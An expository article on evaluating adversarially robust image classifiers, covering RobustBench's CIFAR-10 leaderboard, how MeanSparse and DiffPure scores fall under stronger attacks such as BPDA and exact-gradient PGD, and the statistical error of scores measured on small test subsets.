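The table below shows how the highest CIFAR-10 scores at 8/255 changed over time, using publication dates from RobustBench. Carmon and colleagues trained their 2019 network with additional real images, which many later entries reused. In 2023, Wang, Pang and colleagues and then Peng and colleagues took the lead by training with synthetic images.

| Network | Year | Additional training images | AutoAttack | Best known |
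|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 2018 | none | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| Carmon and colleagues | 2019 | real | 59.53% | 59.53% |
| Gowal and colleagues | 2020 | real | 65.88% | 65.87% |
| Rebuffi and colleagues | 2021 | real | 66.58% | 66.56% |
| Wang, Pang and colleagues | 2023 | 50 million synthetic | 70.69% | 70.69% |
| Peng and colleagues | 2023 | 50 million synthetic | 71.07% | 71.07% |
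| Bartoldson and colleagues | 2024 | 300 million synthetic | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse, added to the previous network | 2024 | as above | 75.28% | 73.10% |

About half of the rise came before the end of 2019. A copy of the table on Carlini's website, apparently from 2024, still ranks Peng and colleagues first, with 71.07%. MeanSparse then raised the highest AutoAttack score to 75.28%. According to Bunzel, it also had the highest AutoAttack scores on the other l-infinity leaderboards, with 44.78% on CIFAR-100 and 62.12% on ImageNet.

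### What MeanSparse does

Amini and colleagues' MeanSparse is an operation that researchers insert into a network after adversarial training has finished. Inside a network, each image produces many intermediate values, called features. Over the training images, the values of a given feature have a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. MeanSparse replaces a value $a$ with the mean if the two are close, and otherwise leaves it alone:

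$$m(a) = \begin{cases} \mu & \text{if } |a - \mu| \le \alpha\sigma \\ a & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the width of the flattened band. The idea is that small variations around the mean contribute little to the right answer, but an attacker can combine many of them to cause a wrong one. Suppose a feature has a mean of 0.50 and the band runs from 0.45 to 0.55. If an attack pushes the value from 0.52 to 0.54, the output stays at 0.50. Flattening lowers standard accuracy only slightly. On Bartoldson and colleagues' network, it fell from 93.68% to 93.60%, a difference of eight images.

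The same operation also makes gradients less useful to an attack. Inside the band the output is constant, so its slope is zero and doesn't show that pushing the value further would help. At the edge of the band the output jumps. Raising the input from 0.549 to 0.551 raises the output from 0.50 to 0.551, about 25 times the change in the input. A defence that rounds colour values produces the same flat stretches and jumps. MeanSparse still technically meets the first entry condition, because features outside the band pass gradients on.

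### MeanSparse under a stronger attack

An attacker can easily apply BPDA to MeanSparse. The attacker runs the network with MeanSparse in place but computes the gradient as if the operation left every value unchanged. RobustBench attributes MeanSparse's lower CIFAR-10 scores to Auto-PGD with BPDA, run with both Auto-PGD losses.

The important comparison is between each modified network and the one it started from. Bunzel gives the AutoAttack scores for the l2 and ImageNet rows below, and Croce and colleagues list the lower scores. In the last row, an older case, Kang and colleagues added a neural ODE block, which processes features by solving a differential equation, to the network of Rebuffi and colleagues.

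| Addition and leaderboard | Original network | Modified, AutoAttack | Modified, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, l-infinity (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, l-infinity (Peng and colleagues) | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, l2 | 84.97% | 87.28% | 84.33% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100, l-infinity | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
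| MeanSparse, ImageNet, l-infinity | 59.56% | 62.12% | 58.92% |
| Neural ODE block, CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

In every row, the addition seems to make the network between 1 and almost 5 points more robust under AutoAttack, but the best-known score is lower than the original network's. The original network in the l2 row is inferred from its having the same architecture and almost the same standard accuracy as the modified one. The documentation doesn't explain why the l2 and ImageNet scores fell, but BPDA is the likely reason.

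The comparison is fair to MeanSparse because the original networks have no such operation for BPDA to replace. All the scores are upper bounds on robust accuracy. MeanSparse could therefore have a small real benefit if AutoAttack overestimates the accuracy of the original networks more than BPDA overestimates that of the modified ones, but these results give no evidence of one.

An even simpler attack worked against the neural ODE block. It computed perturbations on the original network of Rebuffi and colleagues, without the block, and applied them to the modified network. Combined with AutoAttack, these perturbations lowered robust accuracy by 7 points. An evaluator can run this check on any defence added to a public network.

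RobustBench's automatic warning flagged the neural ODE network, but not MeanSparse on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The warning depends on Square Attack succeeding where the gradient-based attacks failed, and a defence can obstruct the gradients without making Square Attack more effective. MeanSparse is still first in the AutoAttack column, and Bunzel, who uses that column, names it the most robust model on all four leaderboards for norm-limited attacks. When sorted by best-known accuracy, the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 leaderboards have the original network first and MeanSparse second. On ImageNet, a network called MIMIR leads with 59.68%, six images ahead of the runner-up, and MeanSparse is third.

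### Over-adaptation and upkeep

RobustBench invites attacks designed for particular entries because new defences may adapt too closely to AutoAttack. This can happen without any intention to cheat. Researchers who try many ideas and keep the ones that raise the AutoAttack score will keep some that only make AutoAttack less effective, along with some that make the network more robust.

The CIFAR-10 table gives a rough idea of how often this has happened. For 83 of its 99 rows, the best-known accuracy equals the AutoAttack accuracy, and for another 11 it is at most 0.13 points lower. The five larger gaps are for k-winners-take-all, the neural ODE network, the two MeanSparse networks and MixedNUTS, which combines the outputs of a robust network and an ordinary one. All five contain something unusual, which supports trusting AutoAttack for plain adversarially trained networks and doubting it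 for anything with an added component. The 83 rows are weaker evidence than they seem, though, because many of those networks may never have been tested with a serious attack designed for them.

In July 2026, Bunzel counted 186 robust models on RobustBench's four leaderboards, and the most recent dated from 2024. The code repository of Croce and colleagues seems to have last changed in early 2025 at the latest, and its latest news item is from May 2022. It isn't clear whether researchers stopped submitting networks or the maintainers stopped adding them. Running costs are unlikely to be the obstacle, since Croce and colleagues originally planned to host the website for free, pay two dollars a month to store the networks and run the evaluations on their own research groups' computers. The project most needs people with time to check submissions and design attacks for the unusual ones.

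The choice of attack has not changed either. Croce and colleagues promised to replace AutoAttack if another tuning-free attack consistently beat it on many networks with similar computation. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (2025) presents a candidate that fooled most of the robust networks in its tests more often than AutoAttack did, with about 1/38 of the forward passes and 1/16 of the backward passes. The new attack would need independent tests before it could replace AutoAttack, and RobustBench's collection of networks is well suited to them.

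Even without new entries, the leaderboard is still the best place to compare defences published up to 2024, because the maintainers ran the same attacks on the same images and usually had access to the networks. It can't be used to show that a defence from 2025 or 2026 is the best so far. To judge that, a reader needs the new network's score on all the test images, its closest competitors' scores under the same attack, and the result of an attack designed for whatever the new defence adds.

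## Why a score on 512 images can mislead

RobustBench attacks every CIFAR test image, but many papers attack far fewer. Nie and colleagues used 512 to test DiffPure, a defence that cleans each image with a diffusion model before classifying it. Later papers on similar defences cite this work when they also use 512. With so few images, a network that scores 65% could easily have scored 62% or 68% if the researchers had drawn different ones.

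### The standard error of a score

Suppose that a researcher draws $n$ test images at random and attacks them. Let $s_i$ be 1 if the network still classifies image $i$ correctly and 0 if it does not, and let $p$ be the network's accuracy over all the images that the researcher could have drawn. Each $s_i$ is 1 with probability $p$, so its average is $p$ and its variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(s_i) = p\,(1-p)^2 + (1-p)\,p^2 = p(1-p).$$

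The score is the sum of the $s_i$ divided by $n$. Variances of independent draws add up to $n\,p(1-p)$, and dividing the sum by $n$ divides its variance by $n^2$. The square root of the result is the binomial standard error:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With several hundred images, the score is approximately normally distributed, so about 95% of draws give a score within 1.96 standard errors of $p$. For a robust accuracy of 65% on 512 images, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.65 \times 0.35 / 512} \approx 0.021$, or 2.1 percentage points, so the 95% margin is 4.1 points.

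| Images attacked | Standard error | 95% margin, new images | 95% margin, full 10,000-image test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 2.1 points | 4.1 points | 4.0 points |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| 2,500 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 5,000 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many images. The margin also depends on the accuracy. On 512 images, it is widest at 50% accuracy, where it is 4.3 points, and falls to 2.2 points at 93%. Robust accuracy is usually much closer to 50% than standard accuracy is, so it usually has the wider margin on the same images.

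### Full test set or new images

The last two columns differ because a score on a subset can be an estimate of two things. One is the score that the network would get on the whole test set, which is what RobustBench publishes for CIFAR. The subset already contains part of that test set, so the error is slightly smaller. If the test set has $N$ images, the *finite-population correction* multiplies the standard error by

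$$\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{N-1}}.$$

The finite population correction multiplies the standard error by 0.974 for a sample of 512 out of 10,000 images, which hardly matters. The factor is 0.71 for 5,000 images and zero for all 10,000, where nothing is left to estimate.

The other target is the network's accuracy on new images from the same source. The correction does not apply here, and even a score on the full CIFAR-10 test set has a margin of 0.9 points. RobustBench gives its scores to two decimal places, which are exact for those 10,000 images but much less precise as predictions of accuracy on another 10,000.

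### Eleven networks scored twice

Nie and colleagues compared DiffPure with adversarially trained networks from RobustBench. They ran AutoAttack on those networks too, on their own 512 images, and an appendix lists the results beside RobustBench's scores for the full test set. These are the 11 CIFAR-10 networks at an l-infinity budget of 8/255:

| Network | Architecture | Extra data | 10,000 images | 512 images | Difference |
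|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, 2020 | WideResNet-28-10 | yes | 59.64% | 59.96% | +0.32 |
| Wu, 2020 | WideResNet-28-10 | yes | 60.04% | 62.11% | +2.07 |
| Gowal, 2020 | WideResNet-28-10 | yes | 62.80% | 62.70% | −0.10 |
| Wu, 2020 | WideResNet-28-10 | no | 56.17% | 59.18% | +3.01 |
| Rebuffi, 2021 | WideResNet-28-10 | no | 60.75% | 61.72% | +0.97 |
| Gowal, 2021 | WideResNet-28-10 | no | 63.44% | 65.24% | +1.80 |
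| Gowal, 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | yes | 65.88% | 66.02% | +0.14 |
| Rebuffi, 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | yes | 66.58% | 68.56% | +1.98 |
| Gowal, 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | no | 57.20% | 59.57% | +2.37 |
| Rebuffi, 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | no | 64.25% | 64.46% | +0.21 |
| Gowal, 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | no | 66.11% | 66.60% | +0.49 |

Ten of the 11 networks score higher on the subset. The average difference is 1.2 points and the largest is 3.01. These differences are not independent, because all the networks were tested on the same 512 images, and largely the same images are hard for each of them. A subset that is slightly too easy therefore raises nearly all the scores together. If the differences were independent, ten or more would have the same sign only about 1% of the time.

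Nie and colleagues conclude from these comparisons that the gap is below 1.5 points for most networks and that "the relative performances of different methods remain the same". The first statement is only narrowly true for this table, where five of the 11 differences are larger than 1.5 points. Chance would produce about that many. For a network with a robust accuracy of 62%, the score on 512 random images differs from the full-set score by more than 1.5 points about 47% of the time.

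The second statement is wrong. On the full test set, Rebuffi's smaller network without extra data beats Wu's network with extra data by 0.71 points. On the subset, Wu's network is ahead by 0.39 points, or two images. A second pair swaps order if the two architectures are ranked together. Rebuffi's larger network without extra data leads Gowal's smaller 2021 network by 0.81 points on the full set but trails it by 0.78 on the subset. Only seven of the 55 pairs are less than one point apart on the full set, and two of those seven swap. So the subset correctly ranks networks whose accuracies are far apart but is unreliable for close ones, which are often the ones a new paper needs to separate.

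The appendix makes the same comparison for ten CIFAR-10 networks under l2 attacks. The differences average almost exactly zero, and the largest is 1.68 points. Seven networks score lower on the subset and three score higher. Two pairs of networks with similar architectures still change order. Since the paper describes a single fixed subset per dataset, the same 512 images were apparently a little too easy for one group of networks and about right for another, so subtracting a standard amount would not correct a subset score.

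On ImageNet, all four networks that Nie and colleagues tested twice score higher on the subset:

| Network | Architecture | RobustBench | 512 images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engstrom, 2019 | ResNet-50 | 29.22% | 31.06% | +1.84 |
| Wong, 2020 | ResNet-50 | 26.24% | 26.95% | +0.71 |
| Salman, 2020 | ResNet-50 | 34.96% | 37.89% | +2.93 |
| Salman, 2020 | WideResNet-50-2 | 38.14% | 39.25% | +1.11 |

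The average difference is 1.6 points, and the order does not change. RobustBench uses 5,000 of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, although the appendix describes its scores as results on the whole test set. Both columns therefore come from samples, and at an accuracy of 35%, the larger sample has a margin of error of about 1.3 points.

All 25 differences in the three comparisons are within the 95% margin for 512 images. Random sampling can explain differences of this size, so there is no sign that anything went wrong in the evaluation.

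### What the plus-or-minus leaves out

Nie and colleagues report DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 70.64 ± 0.39%. The 512 images were fixed, so the 0.39 can only reflect randomness in the defence and the attack. DiffPure adds random noise to every image, so its predictions can vary from run to run. The 0.39 does not include the four-point margin that comes from testing on only 512 images.

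Let $p_i$ be the chance that image $i$ survives a run, and suppose that a researcher averages the score over $R$ runs on the same $n$ images. The variance of the average then has two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(p_i)}{n} + \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[p_i(1-p_i)\big]}{nR}$$

The first part comes from which images the researcher drew, and the second from chance within the runs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the same two parts in tests of language models and calls them data noise and prediction noise. More runs on the same images reduce only the second part, and a plus-or-minus calculated from those runs measures only that part.

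For DiffPure, the second part, the variation between runs, is tiny. If 0.39 points is the standard deviation of a single run, the full standard error for one run is 2.01 points, and averaging infinitely many runs would reduce it only to 1.97. The reported ± is about a fifth of the error relevant to comparing the score with results on other images.

Pooling the runs does not help either. Five runs on 512 images give 2,560 outcomes, and putting $n = 2{,}560$ into the binomial formula would give a standard error of 0.9 points instead of 2.1. That would be a mistake, because the five outcomes for one image are nearly copies of each other. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) discusses the same problem in reading tests for language models, where several questions belong to one passage. Its remedy is a clustered standard error, which adds a term for outcomes that rise and fall together:

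$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{c}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \ne i}(s_{i,c}-\bar s)(s_{j,c}-\bar s)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of outcomes, $\bar s$ is the average score, and each cluster $c$ contains the runs on one image. If all five runs agree on every image, the formula gives exactly the standard error for 512 images. If the outcomes within a cluster are unrelated, the extra term is close to zero.

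*AMRM-Pure* (2026), which presents another purification defence, reports averages over five random seeds on 512 images per dataset. Averaging reduces sampling error only if the images also change with each seed. The 95% margin at 65% accuracy would then be about 1.8 points. If the seeds change only the noise in the defence and the attack, the margin remains about four points.

### Subset scores beside full-set scores

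Nie and colleagues avoided a common error by rescoring the RobustBench networks on the same 512 images they used for DiffPure. DiffPure's 70.64% is 5.4 points above the score of the best network of the same architecture without extra data on those images. Using that network's RobustBench score instead would have widened the lead to 7.2 points, only because the subset was easier for that network.

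Nie and colleagues did not test every competing network on the subset themselves. Their largest reported ImageNet improvement, 7.68 points, compares DiffPure's 43.18% on the subset with a score of 35.50% copied from another paper. In the four cases where they did test an ImageNet network themselves, its score rose by 0.7 to 2.9 points, so a fair comparison might well have given a smaller lead.

*AMRM-Pure* compares its defences with adversarially trained networks in a similar way. It lists a robust accuracy of 60.73% for Rebuffi's WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, which is the best-known score that Croce and colleagues give for the full test set. This can't be a score on 512 images, because 310 correct images give 60.55% and 311 give 60.74%. The best of the table's three baselines scores 63.35%, which is also impossible on 512 images. One version of the new defence scores 64.97%, a lead of 1.6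 points, but the sampling margin of that score is about four points. Another version scores 75.83%, and sampling error can't explain its lead of more than 12 points, although a weak attack could.

A single table row can also mix the two kinds of score. Nie and colleagues measured standard accuracy on the whole test set, because it needs no attack, and robust accuracy on the subset. Their row for Wu's network without extra data lists 85.36% and 59.18%, which suggests that the attack lowers accuracy by 26.2 points. On the full test set, the drop is 29.2 points. Readers often subtract one score from the other, but the difference is meaningful only if both come from the same images. Reznik and colleagues avoid the problem by listing both accuracies of their four ImageNet networks on the same 1,000 validation images.

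### Comparing two models on the same images

The strongest statistical argument for subsets is that comparing two models requires less precision than scoring one. If both models are tested on the same images, an unusually easy set raises both scores, and much of the error cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

For models A and B, let $b$ be the share of images that only A classifies correctly under attack, and $c$ the share that only B does. On each image, A's result minus B's result is 1, −1 or 0. The average of these values is A's lead, $b - c$. Their squares average $b + c$, the share of images on which the models disagree. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average, so the standard error of the lead is

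$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{(b+c)-(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

Only images that one model classifies correctly and the other gets wrong contribute to the margin of error on the difference between their scores. If two models with similar scores disagree in this way on 10% of 512 images, the margin is $1.96\sqrt{0.10/512}$, or about 2.7 points. If two models with 65% accuracy were each tested on their own random set of 512 images, the margin would be 5.8 points. Ten percent of 512 is about 51 images, and a lead becomes convincing when one model is right on roughly 33 of them and the other on 18.

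Image classifiers tend to fail on the same images. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) compared all 2,145 pairs of 66 ordinary ImageNet classifiers. Their average accuracy was 75.6%, so two that made mistakes independently would agree, by both being right or both being wrong, on about 63% of images. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) reports that the observed agreement was about 25 points higher, so a typical pair disagreed on about 12% of images. The later paper also counted how often the less accurate model of a pair was right where the more accurate one was wrong. This happened on fewer than 9% of images for every pair and on fewer than 5% for 76% of the pairs.

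Those figures are for unaltered images. Models could disagree more under attack, but results for the 11 networks in the DiffPure appendix suggest the increase is small. The differences between their subset and full-set scores average 1.2 points, with a standard deviation of 1.1. This implies that one network's lead over another has a standard error of about 1.5 points and a 95% margin of about three. The paired formula gives the same values when two models disagree on roughly 12% of images.

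By this standard, DiffPure's lead of 5.4 points was probably not due to which images were sampled. It would fall within the margin only if DiffPure and the other network disagreed on at least 39% of the images, which is close to the rate of about 44% for two unrelated models with these scores. The lead disappeared later because stronger attacks lowered DiffPure's score.

Few papers report how often two models disagree, so readers usually can't calculate the paired margin. Separate error bars for each model are not a substitute, because the lead required depends on the pair. Two models with overlapping error bars may still differ reliably if they fail on nearly the same images. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* concludes that a leaderboard generally can't give each model a single error bar that works for every comparison. If researchers published which images survived for each model,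 anyone could calculate $b$ and $c$ for any pair.

### Why researchers attack so few images

The other argument is computing time, which is a serious concern for purification. On a V100 graphics processor, Nie and colleagues took 0.055 seconds to classify one CIFAR-10 image without DiffPure and 10.56 seconds with it. Larger batches take less time per image. *AMRM-Pure* measured 12.39 seconds for DiffPure per batch of 32 images on an A40 processor. An attack with 100 steps that averages each gradient over 20 random runs passes every image through the defence 2,000 times. At that speed, the forward passes would take more than four days for 512 images and about three months for 10,000, and computing the gradients would take additional time.

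This argument applies to the slow defence but not to the networks it is compared with. AutoAttack takes about half a day to evaluate an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 on the full test set, and RobustBench has usually run that evaluation already. So researchers can report two scores for each such network, as Nie and colleagues did in their appendix. The subset score allows a paired comparison with the slow defence, and the difference between the two scores shows how easy the subset was.

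### Better estimates from the same number of attacks

A researcher who can afford only 512 attacks can still choose the images more cleverly. In *stratified sampling*, the researcher first divides the test set into groups and then draws from each in proportion to its size. Group sizes then no longer vary by chance, and only the variation inside the groups contributes to the error. If group $h$ makes up a share $W_h$ of the test set and has accuracy $p_h$, the standard error for new images becomes

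$$\text{SE}_{\text{stratified}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_h W_h\, p_h(1-p_h)}.$$

The gain depends on how much accuracy differs between the groups. Suppose that robust accuracy is 65% overall and varies between the ten CIFAR-10 classes with a standard deviation of 12 points. Drawing equally from each class then reduces the margin on 512 images only from 4.1 to 4.0 points. If the researcher could instead split the test set into an easy half with 95% accuracy and a hard half with 35%, the margin would fall to 3.2 points.

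Finding such groups requires a cheap prediction of which images the model will get right. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) studies this for the ordinary accuracy of image classifiers. Besides stratified sampling it tests a *difference estimator*, which starts from a prediction $m_i$ for every image in the test set and uses the sampled images to correct it:

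$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in \text{sample}} (s_i - m_i)$$

If the predictions overstate accuracy by five points on average, the second term subtracts about five points. Bad predictions therefore make the estimate noisier but do not bias it. The paper reports up to a tenfold gain in precision on CIFAR-10, but only modest gains on a dataset of car photographs and smaller ones in some other cases. The gain depends on how well the predictions match the model's actual errors.

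Robust accuracy needs a prediction of which images will survive an attack. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, propose the logit margin, which is the network's highest class score minus its second-highest. It takes one pass through the network. For most of the robust networks they tested, images with a small logit margin were also the ones that needed the smallest perturbation to change the answer. They use this to estimate the full-set score:

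1. Draw 500 test images and search for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer on each.
2. Find the logit margin that best separates the images that fail within the budget from those that hold out, so that the resulting estimate matches the robust accuracy on the 500.
3. Compute the logit margin of all 10,000 test images, and count those that the network classifies correctly with a margin above this threshold.

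On most of the CIFAR-10 networks, the estimate was on average less than two points away from RobustBench's score with as few as 300 attacked images. This is only a modest improvement over simple counting. At a robust accuracy of 65%, counting how many of 300 random images the network still classifies correctly under attack gives an average error of about 2.2 points. For some networks, 100 images were enough for a good estimate.

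The method failed on two CIFAR-10 networks whose logit margins were only weakly related to the size of the perturbation needed to fool them. On a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (both rank all images identically), these networks scored 0.28 and 0.43, while most others scored above 0.7. The 500 attacked images can reveal such a weak relation before anyone relies on the estimate. The method also can't be more reliable than the attack in its first step. Ngnawé and colleagues used FAB, which failed completely on the k-winners-take-all network that other attacks broke.

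Using the logit margin as the prediction in a difference estimator would be safer, though the attack would still have to be strong. On the two networks where the margin predicts poorly, the correction term would remove the bias, and the result would be about as uncertain as an ordinary subset score.

### Subset sizes in 2025 and 2026

Small subsets remain common. *MANI-Pure* (2025), another purification defence, uses 512 random images from CIFAR-10 and 1,000 from ImageNet, and cites earlier papers for the choice. *AMRM-Pure* (July 2026) uses 512 images from each of its datasets. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* uses 2,500 CIFAR test images, a quarter of the test set, drawn once and then kept fixed. This is considerably better, with a margin of error of 1.9 points at 65% accuracy.

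Papers about attacks also use subsets, but the risk is lower because they usually run several attacks against one network on the same images. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) tests attacks that change only a few pixels. It uses CIFAR-10 test images 2000 to 3999, or 1,000 of them for the larger networks, and ImageNet validation images 1000 to 1999. Identifying the images by number takes one sentence and lets other researchers run a paired comparison later. With only a phrase such as "512 randomly selected images", they can't do so unless the code or the list is public.

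*How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) uses all 10,000 images for each CIFAR dataset. For ImageNet, it draws one validation image from each of the 1,000 classes and uses the same images for every network. But it calculates an attack's success rate only over images that the network classified correctly before the attack, so the success rates of two networks with different standard accuracies are based on different images. The paired formula therefore doesn't apply directly to these success rates, though it does apply to robust accuracy, which counts every image.

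A shared list brings back the risk that researchers choose models that happen to suit those images. Large test sets can be reused many times before this becomes a problem. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* calculates that, with 50,000 images and an accuracy of 75.6%, researchers could test 257,397 models and still have a 95% chance that every score is within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. The calculation assumes that nobody designs a model in response to earlier scores. With 512 images, even a single model's score comes that close only about 40% of the time.

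Even 1,000 images can be too few for the comparisons people make with them. On the images that Reznik and colleagues use, Swin-L scores 62.3% under AutoAttack and ConvNeXt-L scores 60.1%, a lead of 2.2 points, or 22 images. If the two networks disagree on 10% of the images, the paired margin is 2.0 points, slightly less than the lead. If they disagree on 15%, the margin is 2.4 points and the order could be due to chance.

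## Randomised and purifying defences: when the attack is too weak

DiffPure's published robust accuracy of about 70% on CIFAR-10 was measured on only 512 images, which made it uncertain by about four points. The attack was a much larger source of error, since the score fell by about 24 points when other researchers attacked the same defence with better gradients.

### Cleaning an image with a diffusion model

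Adversarial purification tries to remove the attacker's perturbation before an ordinary classifier receives the image. Nie and colleagues do this with a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to turn noise into pictures by removing a little noise at a time. DiffPure handles a CIFAR-10 image in three steps:

1. Add random noise. The defence shrinks the colour values slightly and adds Gaussian noise $\nu$, which gives $\sqrt{\alpha}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\nu$.
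2. Run the diffusion model 100 times. Each pass removes part of the noise and adds a small amount of fresh randomness.
3. Pass the result to the classifier, which needs no special training.

Against l-infinity attacks, Nie and colleagues use an $\alpha$ of about 0.90, which gives the noise a standard deviation of about 41 steps out of 255, five times the attacker's limit of 8. The noise is meant to mask the perturbation so that the diffusion model restores the frog without the attacker's changes, but too much noise would erase the frog as well.

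Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise makes attacked images, as a group, statistically more similar to unaltered ones. This doesn't guarantee that any particular image will get the right label. They also prove an upper bound on the distance between the purified image and the original, but Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) point out in *ADBM* that this bound is always at least as large as the perturbation, so it can't show that purification removes the perturbation.

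An attack that does not account for the purifier barely lowers the defended classifier's accuracy. AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 0% without purification, but when Nie and colleagues passed the same altered images through DiffPure, accuracy was 89.58%, about the same as on unaltered images. A serious attack has to find perturbations that still fool the classifier after purification.

### Getting a gradient through 100 steps

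Let $x_{100}$ be the noisy image and $x_0$ the purified one. The gradient of the loss is a product with one factor for every denoising step:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{100}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_0}\cdot\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial x_1}\cdot\frac{\partial x_1}{\partial x_2}\cdots\frac{\partial x_{99}}{\partial x_{100}}$$

Each factor depends on the values inside a large network during one pass. Storing them for all 100 passes takes about 100 times the memory of a single pass, more than most graphics processors have. Researchers have used four ways around this:

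| Method | How it saves memory | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | Skips the purifier when computing the gradient, as if it left the image unchanged | Rough |
| Adjoint method | Rebuilds the intermediate images by running the denoising backwards | Exact in theory, but numerical errors build up |
| Surrogate process | Computes the gradient through a version with fewer, larger denoising steps | Approximate |
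| Checkpointing | Stores only the intermediate images and the noise, and recomputes the rest one step at a time | Exact |

BPDA works reasonably well on simple filters, which change an ordinary image very little. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that diffusion purifiers make larger, structured changes even to unaltered images, so BPDA's assumption that the output stays close to the input fails. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method for their main results. Lee and Kim introduced the surrogate process in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023). Checkpointing requires extra computation because the attacker has to rerun every denoising step.

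### Averaging over random draws

DiffPure draws new noise each time it classifies an image, so each run has a different gradient. An attacker wants a perturbation that works for most draws, and therefore averages the gradient over several of them. This is called expectation over transformation (EOT). If $f_r$ is the defence with random draw $r$, the attacker computes

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[L(f_r(x), y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\nabla_x L\big(f_{r_h}(x), y\big),$$

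where $H$ is the number of draws, often 20. Suppose that raising a colour value increases the loss on average, but that the slope varies between draws with a standard deviation three times its average. A single draw then gives the right direction about 63% of the time, and the average of 20 draws does so about 93% of the time.

An attack with 200 steps and 20 draws per step, on a defence with 100 denoising steps, takes 200 × 20 × 100 = 400,000 passes through the diffusion model for every image.

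### Robust accuracy when the answer varies

The usual definition of robust accuracy assumes that a model is either right or wrong on a given altered image. For a randomised model, a natural replacement is the probability of a correct answer under the worst perturbation:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\;\Pr_r\Big[\arg\max_c f_r(x_i+\delta)_c = y_i\Big]$$

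The attacker chooses the perturbation $\delta$ without knowing which noise the defence will draw. To estimate robust accuracy against such an attacker, researchers save the altered images and classify them again with fresh noise.

In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) prefer to define the model by its average scores over infinitely many runs, so that its answer no longer varies and the original definition applies. In practice they average 50 runs. For DiffPure, this raised standard accuracy from 89.00% to 93.33% but lowered robust accuracy from 45.69% to 42.75%. Averaging makes the more common outcome for each image more likely, so it helps on images that the defence usually gets right and hurts on those it usually gets wrong.

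An attack on a randomised defence can look too strong if the evaluator checks the prediction after every step and stops at the first mistake. If the defence answers correctly in 99% of runs throughout a 200-step attack, an image has only a 13% chance of passing every check. Du and colleagues, who warn about this practice, re-evaluated *DiffAttack* (2023), which had reported 46.88% robust accuracy for DiffPure, and measured 55.49% with one fresh run per image. They also fixed errors in earlier attack code, so the counting may not explain the whole difference.

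A researcher can also fix the random seed and give it to the attacker. *PurSAMERE* (2026), a newer purification method, does this and reports 69.08% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Fixing the seed keeps randomness from weakening the attack, but the attack used 20 steps of BPDA, which only approximates gradients. DiffPure scored about 81% under BPDA, far above its later scores, so the PurSAMERE result needs to be checked with exact gradients.

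### DiffPure's score from 2022 to 2026

All of these scores are for CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity budget of 8/255, and every attack averaged over 20 draws:

| Evaluation | Classifier | Attack | Gradients | Images | Runs | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | WideResNet-28-10 | AutoAttack | adjoint | 512 | 3 | 70.64 ± 0.39% |
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | WideResNet-70-16 | AutoAttack | adjoint | 512 | 3 | 71.29 ± 0.55% |
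| Lee and Kim, 2023 | WideResNet-28-10 | PGD, 200 steps | surrogate | 512 | 5 | 46.84 ± 1.44% |
| Li and colleagues, 2024 | WideResNet-70-16 | PGD, 200 steps | exact | 512 | 3 | 45.83 ± 1.27% |
| Du and colleagues, 2026 | WideResNet-28-10 | Auto-PGD | exact | about 510 | 1 | 45.69% |

Two entries are inferred. Li and colleagues don't name the classifier next to their score, but it is probably WideResNet-70-16, because they start from 71.29% and use that model in their main CIFAR-10 tests. The sample size for Du and colleagues is probably 510 images, because nearly all the percentages in their comparison correspond to whole numbers of images out of 510.

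Lee and Kim changed both the gradients and the attack, and their other results help to separate the two effects. The score for AutoAttack with adjoint gradients comes from Nie and colleagues:

| Gradients | AutoAttack | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Adjoint | 70.64% | 74.38% |
| Surrogate | 63.60% | 46.84% |

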